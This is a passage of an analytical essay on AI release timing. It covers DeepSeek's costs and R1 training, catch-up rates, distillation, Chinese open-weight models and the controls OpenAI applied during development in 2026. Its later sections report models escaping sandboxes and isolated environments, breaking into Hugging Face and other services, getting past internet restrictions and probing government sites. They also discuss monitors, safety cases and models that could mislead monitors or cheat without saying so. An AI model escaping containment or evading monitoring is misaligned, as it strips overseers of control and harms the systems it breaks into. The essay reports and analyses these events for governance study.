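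DeepSeek stated that the $5.6 million figure leaves out its earlier research and its experiments with designs, algorithms and data. It also leaves out the cost of owning the chips. According to unconfirmed reports, DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of that generation, worth around $1 billion. If so, the final run used 4% of them. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what it cost to invent V3, but a better one to what a skilled imitator would have to spend on computing after reading the report.

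### How R1 learned to reason

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly simple training method. DeepSeek began with the pretrained version of V3 and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A correct attempt earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earned 0, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. Using the right format earned a further reward.

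The training procedure then scored each attempt against the others in its group:

*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and ignore the reward for format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each incorrect one scores −0.58. The procedure makes the model more likely to write text like the correct attempts and less like the incorrect ones. If all 16 attempts fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore achieves little with weak models, and the team saw no meaningful improvement when they tried it on much smaller ones.

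The first result, R1-Zero, learned to reason at length without any human examples. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. About four-fifths of the way through, the team doubled the maximum answer length, and both scores and answer lengths jumped. The whole run took about eight days, so no release schedule could have split this jump in the laboratory into smaller steps.

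R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, the team added a few thousand readable examples, did more reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for o1, and 71.5% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, against 75.7% for o1.

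The reasoning training cost $294,000, about 5% of what V3 cost. DeepSeek first gave that figure in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

### What jumped in January 2025

DeepSeek's own capability jumped with R1, which scored twice as high on the AIME as the 39.2% V3 had scored a month earlier. The frontier did not jump, since R1 only matched a model that OpenAI had already released.

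Access also jumped. o1 had been available only through OpenAI, which showed users the answer but not the full reasoning. R1 displayed its reasoning, and its licence allowed anyone to run and modify it. Users had downloaded it 10.9 million times by September 2025. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that further fine-tuning could weaken the safeguards of a public model like R1.

The largest jump was in expectations. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, apparently because investors thought cheap models would need fewer chips. *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies* cites early evidence against that view. The price of renting Nvidia's H100 chips rose sharply after V3 came out and kept rising after R1.

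This part of the episode weakens the case for iterative deployment. The public had already had months to get used to a model as capable as R1, but investors were surprised that a Chinese company could build one and that the training seemed to cost so little. OpenAI could not have taught them that by releasing its own models more often. DeepSeek had published V3's training cost a month earlier, and investors had largely ignored it.

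### A breakthrough or the usual trend

About a week after R1's release, Amodei disputed the common conclusion that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he called V3 a real engineering achievement but thought its cost was about what one should have expected.

Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars nine to twelve months before he wrote the essay, so on that trend an equally good model would be three or four times cheaper to train by then. Amodei thought V3 was worse than the leading American models by an amount worth about a factor of two in cost. If the trend had simply continued, V3 would therefore be about eight times cheaper to train than those models.

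Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million. V3 was exactly on the trend if the comparable American model cost that much, and somewhat behind it if that model cost $30 million. "A few tens of millions" covers both cases, so Amodei's conclusion that V3 was on trend at best is plausible but not certain. The fourfold rate and the factor of two were also his rough estimates, and he had an interest in the matter because he headed a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

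He was also wrong to describe V3 as purely pretrained, because DeepSeek had already used an early model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning. Some of V3's strength therefore came from the newer method.

Amodei was less impressed by R1, which he thought essentially replicated o1. Reasoning training was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains, and any company with a strong pretrained model could get them. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, asked whether he was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, which the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark had called "significantly more important than R1".

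The commenter had a point, because although OpenAI may well have known that simple rewards for correct answers could teach a model to reason without human examples, DeepSeek published the evidence and the method. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Nature that almost all the year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. Those who called R1 a breakthrough were right that there had been an important change in who knew how to build such models, though they were wrong about the economics.

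Amodei's forecasts have a mixed record. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he predicted that several companies would soon produce models of V3's quality very cheaply, which they did. He also expected that few companies could keep making good reasoning models once spending on reinforcement learning reached hundreds of millions of dollars. But by the summer of 2026, several Chinese companies were still making them.

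### How quickly catching up gets cheaper

Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute or money needed to match an existing capability. It can be faster than frontier progress because followers know the goal is achievable and can learn from the leader's models. Estimates of its rate vary enormously.

The lowest estimate comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025). In *The Price of Progress*, they collected per-token prices for running models from April 2024 onwards and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model needed to complete a benchmark. The price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, which many companies can offer, so competition should keep prices close to costs. They also divided out the falling price of hardware, which left a factor of about 3 a year.

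MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures training compute instead. For each level on a capability index, it tracks the least training compute any model had used to reach that level so far, and fits a line to estimate how fast that minimum fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

At these rates, the time before a rival can match a $100 million model for $10 million ranges from about seven months to more than two years.

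| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress*, algorithms only | Cost of running a model | 3-fold | 25 months |
| Amodei's guess | Cost of training a model | 4-fold | 20 months |
| *The Price of Progress*, all causes | Price of running a model | 5- to 10-fold | 12 to 17 months |
| MIRI post, median | Compute to train a model | 16-fold | 10 months |
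| MIRI post, weighted average | Compute to train a model | 60-fold | 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether efficiency is measured by the compute used to train a model or by the cost of running it. A small reasoning model can make up for modest training by reasoning for longer. The MIRI post compares two models in Alibaba's Qwen series, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one was better and took about a tenth of the training compute, but it was more expensive to run because it generated much more text.

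The figure of 60 also depends heavily on one capability level, where the fitted line fell 30,000-fold a year. Leaving that level out reduces the weighted average to about 25. Newer models may also score better partly because their developers train them for the benchmarks. The post's author accepted much of this uncertainty and estimated 20-fold a year overall, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. A critic who thought the method unreliable still made a forecast that implied a 13-fold fall over the following year.

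Training costs seem more likely to be falling 10- to 25-fold a year than 4-fold or 60-fold. This is the rate that matters most to a rival deciding whether it can afford to build a model. Someone who wants to run thousands of copies of an existing model cares more about the slower fall in running costs.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is one reason catching up can be so cheap. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, which showed how well the method works.

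DeepSeek trained two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The first scored 47.0% on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The second was trained only to imitate about 800,000 examples produced with R1, and it scored 72.6%. R1 itself, which has about twenty times as many parameters, had scored 79.8%.

The examples averaged 5,355 tokens each, for a total of 4.3 billion, or about 1/3,400 of the tokens used to pretrain V3. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, one pass through the examples takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/4,000 of the compute used to pretrain V3. The smaller model had also needed pretraining, but Alibaba had already paid for that and given the weights away.

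An outsider could buy that much text cheaply. In spring 2026 OpenAI charged $4.50 per million output tokens for its small model GPT-5.4 mini, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At that price, 4.3 billion tokens cost about $19,400. A buyer who filtered answers as DeepSeek did would need several times as many tokens, because DeepSeek generated multiple answers to each reasoning question and kept only the correct ones. Tokens from a stronger teacher would also cost more. Even so, the total would be tiny compared with the cost of developing the teacher.

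The distilled model remained weaker than its teacher, and Guo and colleagues think that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. But a rival can distil first and then continue with reinforcement learning, which they say could improve the distilled model substantially.

### What a release gives to a rival

Rivals learn from a release that a capability is possible and worth paying for. After o1, any laboratory could be confident that training models to reason was worth the effort. This probably sped up R1's development, though it is hard to say by how much. DeepSeek's researchers had published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 earlier in 2024, so they might have built a reasoning model without OpenAI's example.

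Rivals can also train on a released model's outputs. In January 2025 the press reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from them. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the R1 paper for Nature, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't, but thought other laboratories' replications showed that the recipe works without copying. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to a small Qwen mathematics model from August 2024, which predates o1's release and so could not have learned from o1's outputs. The resulting model scored about 22% on the AIME, compared with 8% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same model. This supports DeepSeek's denial but does not establish what data R1 was trained on.

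Some copying is unintentional. DeepSeek admits that the web pages it used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. Restricting accounts does not stop this, because once millions of people use a model and post what it writes, every later developer who collects text from the web trains on some of it.

The most open releases include the methods or the weights. DeepSeek published both, and the leading companies benefited. Amodei expected American companies to take any of DeepSeek's efficiency methods that were new to them and use them in training runs costing billions of dollars, spending as much as before but getting better models. A follower's release can therefore speed up progress at the frontier as well as bring more companies close to it.

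### Whether withholding invites a larger surprise

Defenders of release can reply that if a leading company keeps its best models private, a rival will eventually release something comparable, and the public will be less prepared for it.

The steady-progress model from earlier shows when this is true. Suppose the leader improves by 15 points a year, releases its latest model, and then releases nothing more. A rival that trails by eight months needs eight months just to reach what the public already has. If the leader withholds its models for *W* years and the rival trails by *L* years, a release by the rival at the end of that time raises what the public can use by

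*g*(*W* − *L*)

provided that *W* is greater than *L*. After twelve months this comes to 5 points, or twice the rise that two-monthly releases would have brought. A rival only four months behind would cause a rise of 10 points. But if the leader withholds its models for six months, the rival that trails by eight has no surprise to offer.

The defence is a good argument against prolonged secrecy when rivals are close, but a poor one against delaying release by a few months for testing. It is weaker still when rivals rely on distillation, because they fall further behind without access to the leader's outputs. A company that complains of rivals copying its models would struggle to argue convincingly that withholding them would make no difference.

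Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, largely because of its hacking abilities. Three months later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, probably the strongest open-weight model up to that time. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American governments' testing bodies, found K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models at cybersecurity tasks. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore did not lead to a larger surprise from a rival, at least over those months, though this is only a modest test.

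### Chinese open-weight models in 2026

How long a leader can wait depends on the size of its lead. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked only about two months behind.

The difference comes from the choice of tests. V4 almost matched the best American models on well-known mathematics benchmarks. It did much worse on tests that developers could not easily have prepared for, scoring 44% on a private programming benchmark where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. It also solved 32% of difficult hacking challenges, against 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so its estimate deserves more weight, although CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China.

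CAISI's cost comparison somewhat supports Amodei's view that American companies would follow the same trend. On seven benchmarks, V4 cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. V4 was cheaper on five, but by much less than people had claimed for V3.

Kimi K3 revived talk of a breakthrough. It took first place for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) on Arena, a site that ranks models largely by users' votes. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that it also tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the general text ranking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American policymakers had taken comfort from estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with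 U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought the gap had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

That may be fair for the tasks on which K3 did best, but the cyber results show that it was not generally true. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the unevenness. This would make sense because American companies block many dangerous requests, so their models produce fewer examples of hacking for a rival to copy. The Decoder also cites an earlier British estimate that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025.

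Later reports suggest that the American lead is narrowing, but do not show that it has gone. In September DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, whose weights anyone may use commercially. It costs $0.60 per million output tokens off-peak. Early outside tests supported the claim that the model is good value more than any claim that it is clearly ahead in intelligence, according to Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at 3%, the smallest on record, according to 阮 (2026), in *美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低*. This is a gap in benchmark scores, which does not translate directly into months, and scores bunch together as tests become too easy.

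The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. When Epoch AI's index was rising by 8 points a year, an eight-month lag meant a difference of about 5 points. At the later rate of 15 points a year, the same lag means a difference of 10 points.

### Complaints and countermeasures

Shortly before Moonshot published K3's weights, OpenAI and Anthropic warned American officials about distillation. 字母榜's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, describes their concern that Chinese companies could query American models on a huge scale, collect the answers and train cheaper models on them. A company that serves its model over the internet can block suspicious accounts or whole regions, but if a rival distils the model and publishes the weights, neither company can take the capability back.

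Much of the industry resisted broader restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed an open letter on 24 July urging the US government not to limit open-weight models prematurely, and OpenAI and Google joined them within days. Anthropic had not signed by 27 July. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never sought a general ban. He wanted action against industrial-scale distillation, limits on chip exports to China, and safety tests for all powerful models, open or closed.

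An incident at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, gave supporters of open weights a practical example. When an AI agent broke into the company's systems, safety restrictions stopped some closed tools from helping with the investigation. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the agent's actions.

Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that by October the US Department of Homeland Security had restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. China's commerce ministry had proposed that companies get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, with automatic approval for open-source technology. Neither measure would do much to slow imitation, because the American order affects who may sell to the government and the Chinese proposal would leave open releases largely unaffected.

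Measures against distillation also hinder iterative deployment, which relies on wide use. The more people who use a model, and the more of its reasoning they can see, the more material a rival can collect. A company can hide the reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, but users and outside researchers then learn less about how the model works.

### One company's schedule in a field of several

When several companies release models, the public can use the most advanced model any of them has released. A company that releases early can make a rival's later release less surprising, because people will already have seen something similar. But withholding a model can delay public access to that level of capability for no longer than the company's lead over its rivals.

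A single American company's lead is short. In September 2026 OpenAI's best model was two points ahead of Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index, which is less than two months of progress at 15 points a year. If OpenAI had withheld the model for longer than that, Anthropic could probably have released one as good. If the leading American companies agreed to wait, they could extend the delay to roughly the four to eight months by which Chinese models trail, and perhaps longer if those models depend on American outputs. Slowing releases further would require Chinese developers to cooperate too, or chip controls tight enough to keep them behind.

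## Progress inside the laboratory before any release

A new model can have large effects months before the public gets it. Employees work with it, it can help build its successor, and it can do damage outside the company while still in training or testing. The release date doesn't directly affect any of this. If AI comes to do most AI research, the biggest gains may also come between releases. In 2026 OpenAI tightened its controls on development itself. It paused training twice and now requires a safety review before employees can use a new model outside isolation.

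### What unreleased models did in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Retraction Watch reported that the manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. For mathematicians working on those problems, this was a jump, although no product had changed.

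Laboratories can also use a model on a larger scale than their customers do. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) mentions that OpenAI had 10,000 AI agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids move. The most powerful use of a model may therefore come before its release.

Unreleased models also improve AI. The long-running model that escaped its sandbox to post on GitHub had found a better way to shrink the weight adjustments towards the end of training, which reduced the number of steps needed to train the benchmark's small language model. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cite it, the first with 3,030 training steps and the last with 2,890. The gain was small, but one of those entries came from a rival's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7,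 which built on the method while OpenAI's model was still unavailable to the public.

Anthropic estimated in September, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people needed as long as before for the other 74%, research would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The same calculation gives a tenfold speed-up when AI does 90% of the work and a hundredfold speed-up at 99%, so most of the acceleration would come when AI takes over the last few tasks that people still do. METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before. If that is correct, AI must also have helped with work that people led.

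Models can also cause harm before they are released. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, as it explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never planned to release, so even a cautious release schedule would not have covered it.

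### When AI does the research

If AI systems do AI research, better software can speed up further progress by making those systems more capable or more numerous. The runaway version of this process is called a software intelligence explosion because it would come from better algorithms and data, without any extra chips.

Whether the process speeds up or fades depends on the returns to software research, written here as *r*. Under Epoch AI's definition, doubling the total research effort so far multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^*r*, so efficiency doubles if *r* is 1 and quadruples if *r* is 2.

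In a simple model, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the amount it does each month is proportional to the efficiency of the software. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes four months.

With *r* = 2, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.41, for efficiency to double. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much new research as the one before. But the AI researchers are now twice as productive, so it takes only 1.41/2, or about 0.71, times as long. With *r* = 0.5, total effort has to grow fourfold for each doubling. Each doubling takes four times as much new research at twice the speed, and so lasts twice as long as the one before. In general, the length of each doubling changes by a factor of

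2^(1/*r* − 1)

| *r* | First four doublings (months) | Time to a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 8, 16, 32 | 341 years |
| 0.8 | 4, 4.8, 5.7, 6.7 | 8 years |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.2 | 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.8 | 2 years 1 month |
| 2 | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 | 1 year 1 month |

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, and continues but slows down if *r* is below 1. For *r* = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 14 months. Software cannot become infinitely efficient, so the formula must stop holding before then.

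The middle rows matter most, because published estimates of *r* are very uncertain and lie on both sides of 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have pointed out that these estimates assume software efficiency triples each year. In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho now guesses that the gain is tenfold, and thinks the correction would raise *r* several-fold. By the definition above, *r* would only about double, since a tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings of efficiency and a threefold gain is 1.6. That would still raise an *r* of 0.7 to about 1.5.

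### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the feedback

The main objection is that much of the measured software progress may have come from larger training runs, which increase the benefit of scale-dependent methods such as the Transformer. If so, existing estimates overstate *r* because they count those gains as results of research effort. If half the doublings in a tenfold yearly gain came from larger training runs, research would account for a factor of √10, or about 3.2. That is close to the old threefold figure, so the two corrections would nearly cancel.

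Researchers also need chips for experiments. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many new methods "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Suppose a convincing test of a method takes a tenth of a company's chips for a month. The company can then run 120 such tests a year, however many researchers it has.

People who expect an explosion can reply that the limit applies to the number of tests, but progress depends on how much each one achieves. Very capable AI researchers might choose better experiments. They might also find methods that work equally well at every scale, or methods that scale so well that existing chips are enough. They could also get round the bottleneck with better data, such as better tasks for reinforcement learning, though it is unclear how far that would require larger training runs.

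Ho doubts that such methods are easy to find, since people have been looking for them for years. After his review, he thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before, but he doesn't think the shortage of compute rules one out. He still sees a roughly 15% chance that software efficiency would increase 100,000-fold within a year if AI research is automated. That would be slightly faster than the bottom row of the table.

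His doubt about undiscovered methods is reasonable, but it is based on what human researchers have achieved so far. The evidence on compute is also limited, because the experiments on scale dependence used very small models. A laboratory would learn much more from its own records of how many experiments its AI researchers complete and how often the results hold at full size, but outsiders seldom see those records.

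### Release timing during rapid internal progress

Suppose a company releases its best model every two months, and AI takes over its research with *r* = 2. The first release after that includes roughly half a doubling of efficiency. About eleven months in, the sixth to tenth doublings together take only two months, so one release could bring a 32-fold gain. To keep the steps as small as the first, the company would eventually need to release a model about every three days, which would leave too little time to learn much from each model before the next.

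The company could continue to release half a doubling every two months and hold back the rest. After a little over 13 months, its laboratory would have achieved ten doublings and released three of them. The public would see smooth progress, while the best internal system would be 128 times as efficient as the best released one. A rival, a thief or a change of company policy could then bring that whole gain to the public at once, causing the kind of jump that iterative deployment is supposed to avoid.

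If *r* is below 1, the problem is much smaller. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so releases at a fixed interval bring smaller and smaller gains. But a release schedule has little effect on whether *r* is below 1, because *r* depends on how hard it is to find better software. Releasing models can even speed up the research if the developer uses the revenue to buy more chips.

### Rules that apply during development

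OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers dangerous models during development as well as at release. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. A model reaches the Critical level if it could create a danger with no ready precedent. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, even if it never intends to release the model, and has committed to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

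OpenAI defines the Critical level for self-improvement as fully automated AI research and gives two signs of it. The first is an AI research scientist that outperforms people. The second is several months of progress at five times the 2024 rate, fast enough to make an advance like the one from o1 to o3 in about four weeks. The second sign is easier to measure but comes late, because if the company waited three months to be sure, it would already have made about three such advances. METR's estimate of a twofold speedup at Anthropic is well below fivefold, although it uses a slightly different baseline.

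OpenAI applied the rule to a model called Astra in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing work on one of its own models for this reason.

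The slowdown soon extended beyond Astra. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested smaller models for evidence of alignment. Safety research was among the first work to move to the more secure systems.

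OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had missed some training and test runs in which models used tools. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at each token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

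Monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. With a fixed stock of chips, a laboratory that monitored everything would have about a sixth less compute for the work itself. In the simple model above, every doubling would take 20% longer, so a four-month doubling would take 4.8 months. But *r* would stay the same, so monitoring would delay an explosion without preventing it.

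On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model. The public could use it that month. The rule had slowed a model because of test results, before any customer had tried it. A release schedule cannot do that. However, OpenAI was still defining some of the security requirements in the weeks after the first warning, and it judged for itself whether it had met them. One delay of a few weeks is also not much evidence that the company would accept a delay of a year.

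### The September pause and the November review

The stricter controls failed on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past the restrictions on its internet access and contacted a public chatbot. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company's safety case (its structured argument that the run was safe) had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The safety case had also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, which it did.

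The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But about two and a half hours passed before staff stopped the run, according to 日本時事新聞. That is much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August. OpenAI has since built a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This removes the technical delay, but somebody still has to decide to give the order, which may have taken most of the time in September.

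OpenAI stopped the affected run and then extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

Even at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, an eleven-day halt to all progress would delay the growth in task length by only a tenth of a doubling. The pause was useful mainly because OpenAI used it to repair the gap and add two independent layers of protection.

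*Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI now also uses its strongest models to attack the boundaries of its training environment. The models have found new routes to the internet and ways out of hardened virtual machines, which are software-based computers meant to contain a program. This is a sensible precaution, but a company can only test its defences with models it already has. If the next model is far more capable, it may find a weakness that the current models could not.

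OpenAI acknowledges a similar difficulty with safety cases. It calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A jump makes safety cases harder still, because the company has to argue in advance that a model is safe without having seen a similar one.

The review OpenAI described in November comes at the next stage, when a model moves from research to use by staff. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm. Once employees use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk.

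Before a model leaves isolation, reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards. Some tests check for particular failures, such as bypassing security restrictions. Others replay records of real work in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to show how the new model would behave. OpenAI also tests how easy the model is to monitor. For example, a model that states in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it.

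### A pause by one company

Each of these rules binds only the company that adopts it. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew the commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. OpenAI's rules allow it to lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than the rival.

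Anthropic's argument is somewhat persuasive when rivals are a few months behind. It is weaker for short pauses like those of 2026, which delayed OpenAI by weeks and did not clearly weaken its position, since Astra led Epoch AI's public index in September. A laboratory that had to stop for a year would face a much harder choice.

Critics don't want the companies to make this decision. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that keeping humans in charge "will take more than a unilateral temporary pause" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). He wants governments to stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems. OpenAI now also favours laboratories acting together, with government support, to pace development. In September, though, President Donald Trump said that the United States would not be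 "putting on brakes".

A shared limit on the pace of training could slow progress inside a laboratory before release, which release schedules do not address. The limit would need to cover research done by AI as well as the size of training runs, because a laboratory with *r* above 1 could progress quickly without a larger run. Inspectors can count chips fairly easily, but they would find it much harder to check how many of a laboratory's experiments its own models designed.

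### Staged use inside the company

Defenders of iterative deployment can extend it to the period before release. A company could first use a model in isolation, then give it to a few employees, all staff, trusted outsiders and finally the public, learning from each group before moving on to the next. The public would still see a jump if the model was far better than the last one, but the company would have encountered the model's failures in smaller numbers and had time to fix some of them.

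OpenAI's long-running model is the best example. After the failures, OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks and trained the model to remember them better. It then replayed a small set of cases where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The replays were imperfect because the model did not always attempt the same action again, but the company learned things its earlier tests had not revealed.

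Internal use involves fewer people but is not necessarily less dangerous. An employee's copy of the model may be able to change the code that trains its successors or the systems that monitor it, while an ordinary customer's copy cannot. The July break-ins also happened during a test, before the model reached any of the groups that staged deployment is designed to learn from.

A more serious weakness is that outsiders learn little. A company's employees are mostly technical people who know how AI models fail, so their experience with a model is a poor guide to how teenagers, criminals or hospital staff would use it. Legislators cannot try an unreleased model, and other developers cannot prepare for its abilities unless the company describes them. OpenAI normally publishes its detailed test results when it releases a model. It investigates safety failures at earlier stages and discloses them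 where it considers this possible and appropriate, but its own safety advisory group settles disagreements about what to publish.

Independent assessors can fill part of the gap. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, published their own reports on the July incident. In November OpenAI began a pilot, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised outside researchers, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

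OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with American and European AI laws, also concentrates on released models. OpenAI assesses the most serious risks of models it has deployed externally, but it includes internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model evades human oversight. An internal model that greatly accelerated the company's research without evading oversight could therefore fall outside those assessments.

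## What earlier releases are worth when a jump comes

Incremental release might be worthwhile even if it cannot prevent a jump. Its defenders can argue that developers will reuse what they learned from earlier models, that institutions will have begun to adapt, and that a company can restrict or withdraw a model that proves too dangerous. Claude Mythos Preview and its successors tested these claims in 2026. Anthropic reused many of its safety tools but had to rethink what they should block. Software companies adapted quickly, though mostly after the jump. Restrictions worked while the company kept control of the weights.

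### When old precautions no longer fit

OpenAI concedes part of the difficulty when it calls insights from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive" for later systems. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a reply to the same 2025 statement, Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that there can be phase changes between one model and the next, after which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threats. He doesn't, however, expect AI to go from nearly useless to self-improving in an instant. He also thinks safety methods are quite likely to fail just as failure becomes more dangerous, because the same new capabilities can cause both. For example, a model clever enough to mislead its monitors could probably also do more damage once they had missed something.

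A small gain in capability may be enough to cause a phase change. Suppose an AI agent finishes all but one step of a task in an hour, then waits a day for a person to do the last step. A slightly better agent that no longer needs the person finishes the task about 25 times faster, and companies might suddenly use it in a very different way.

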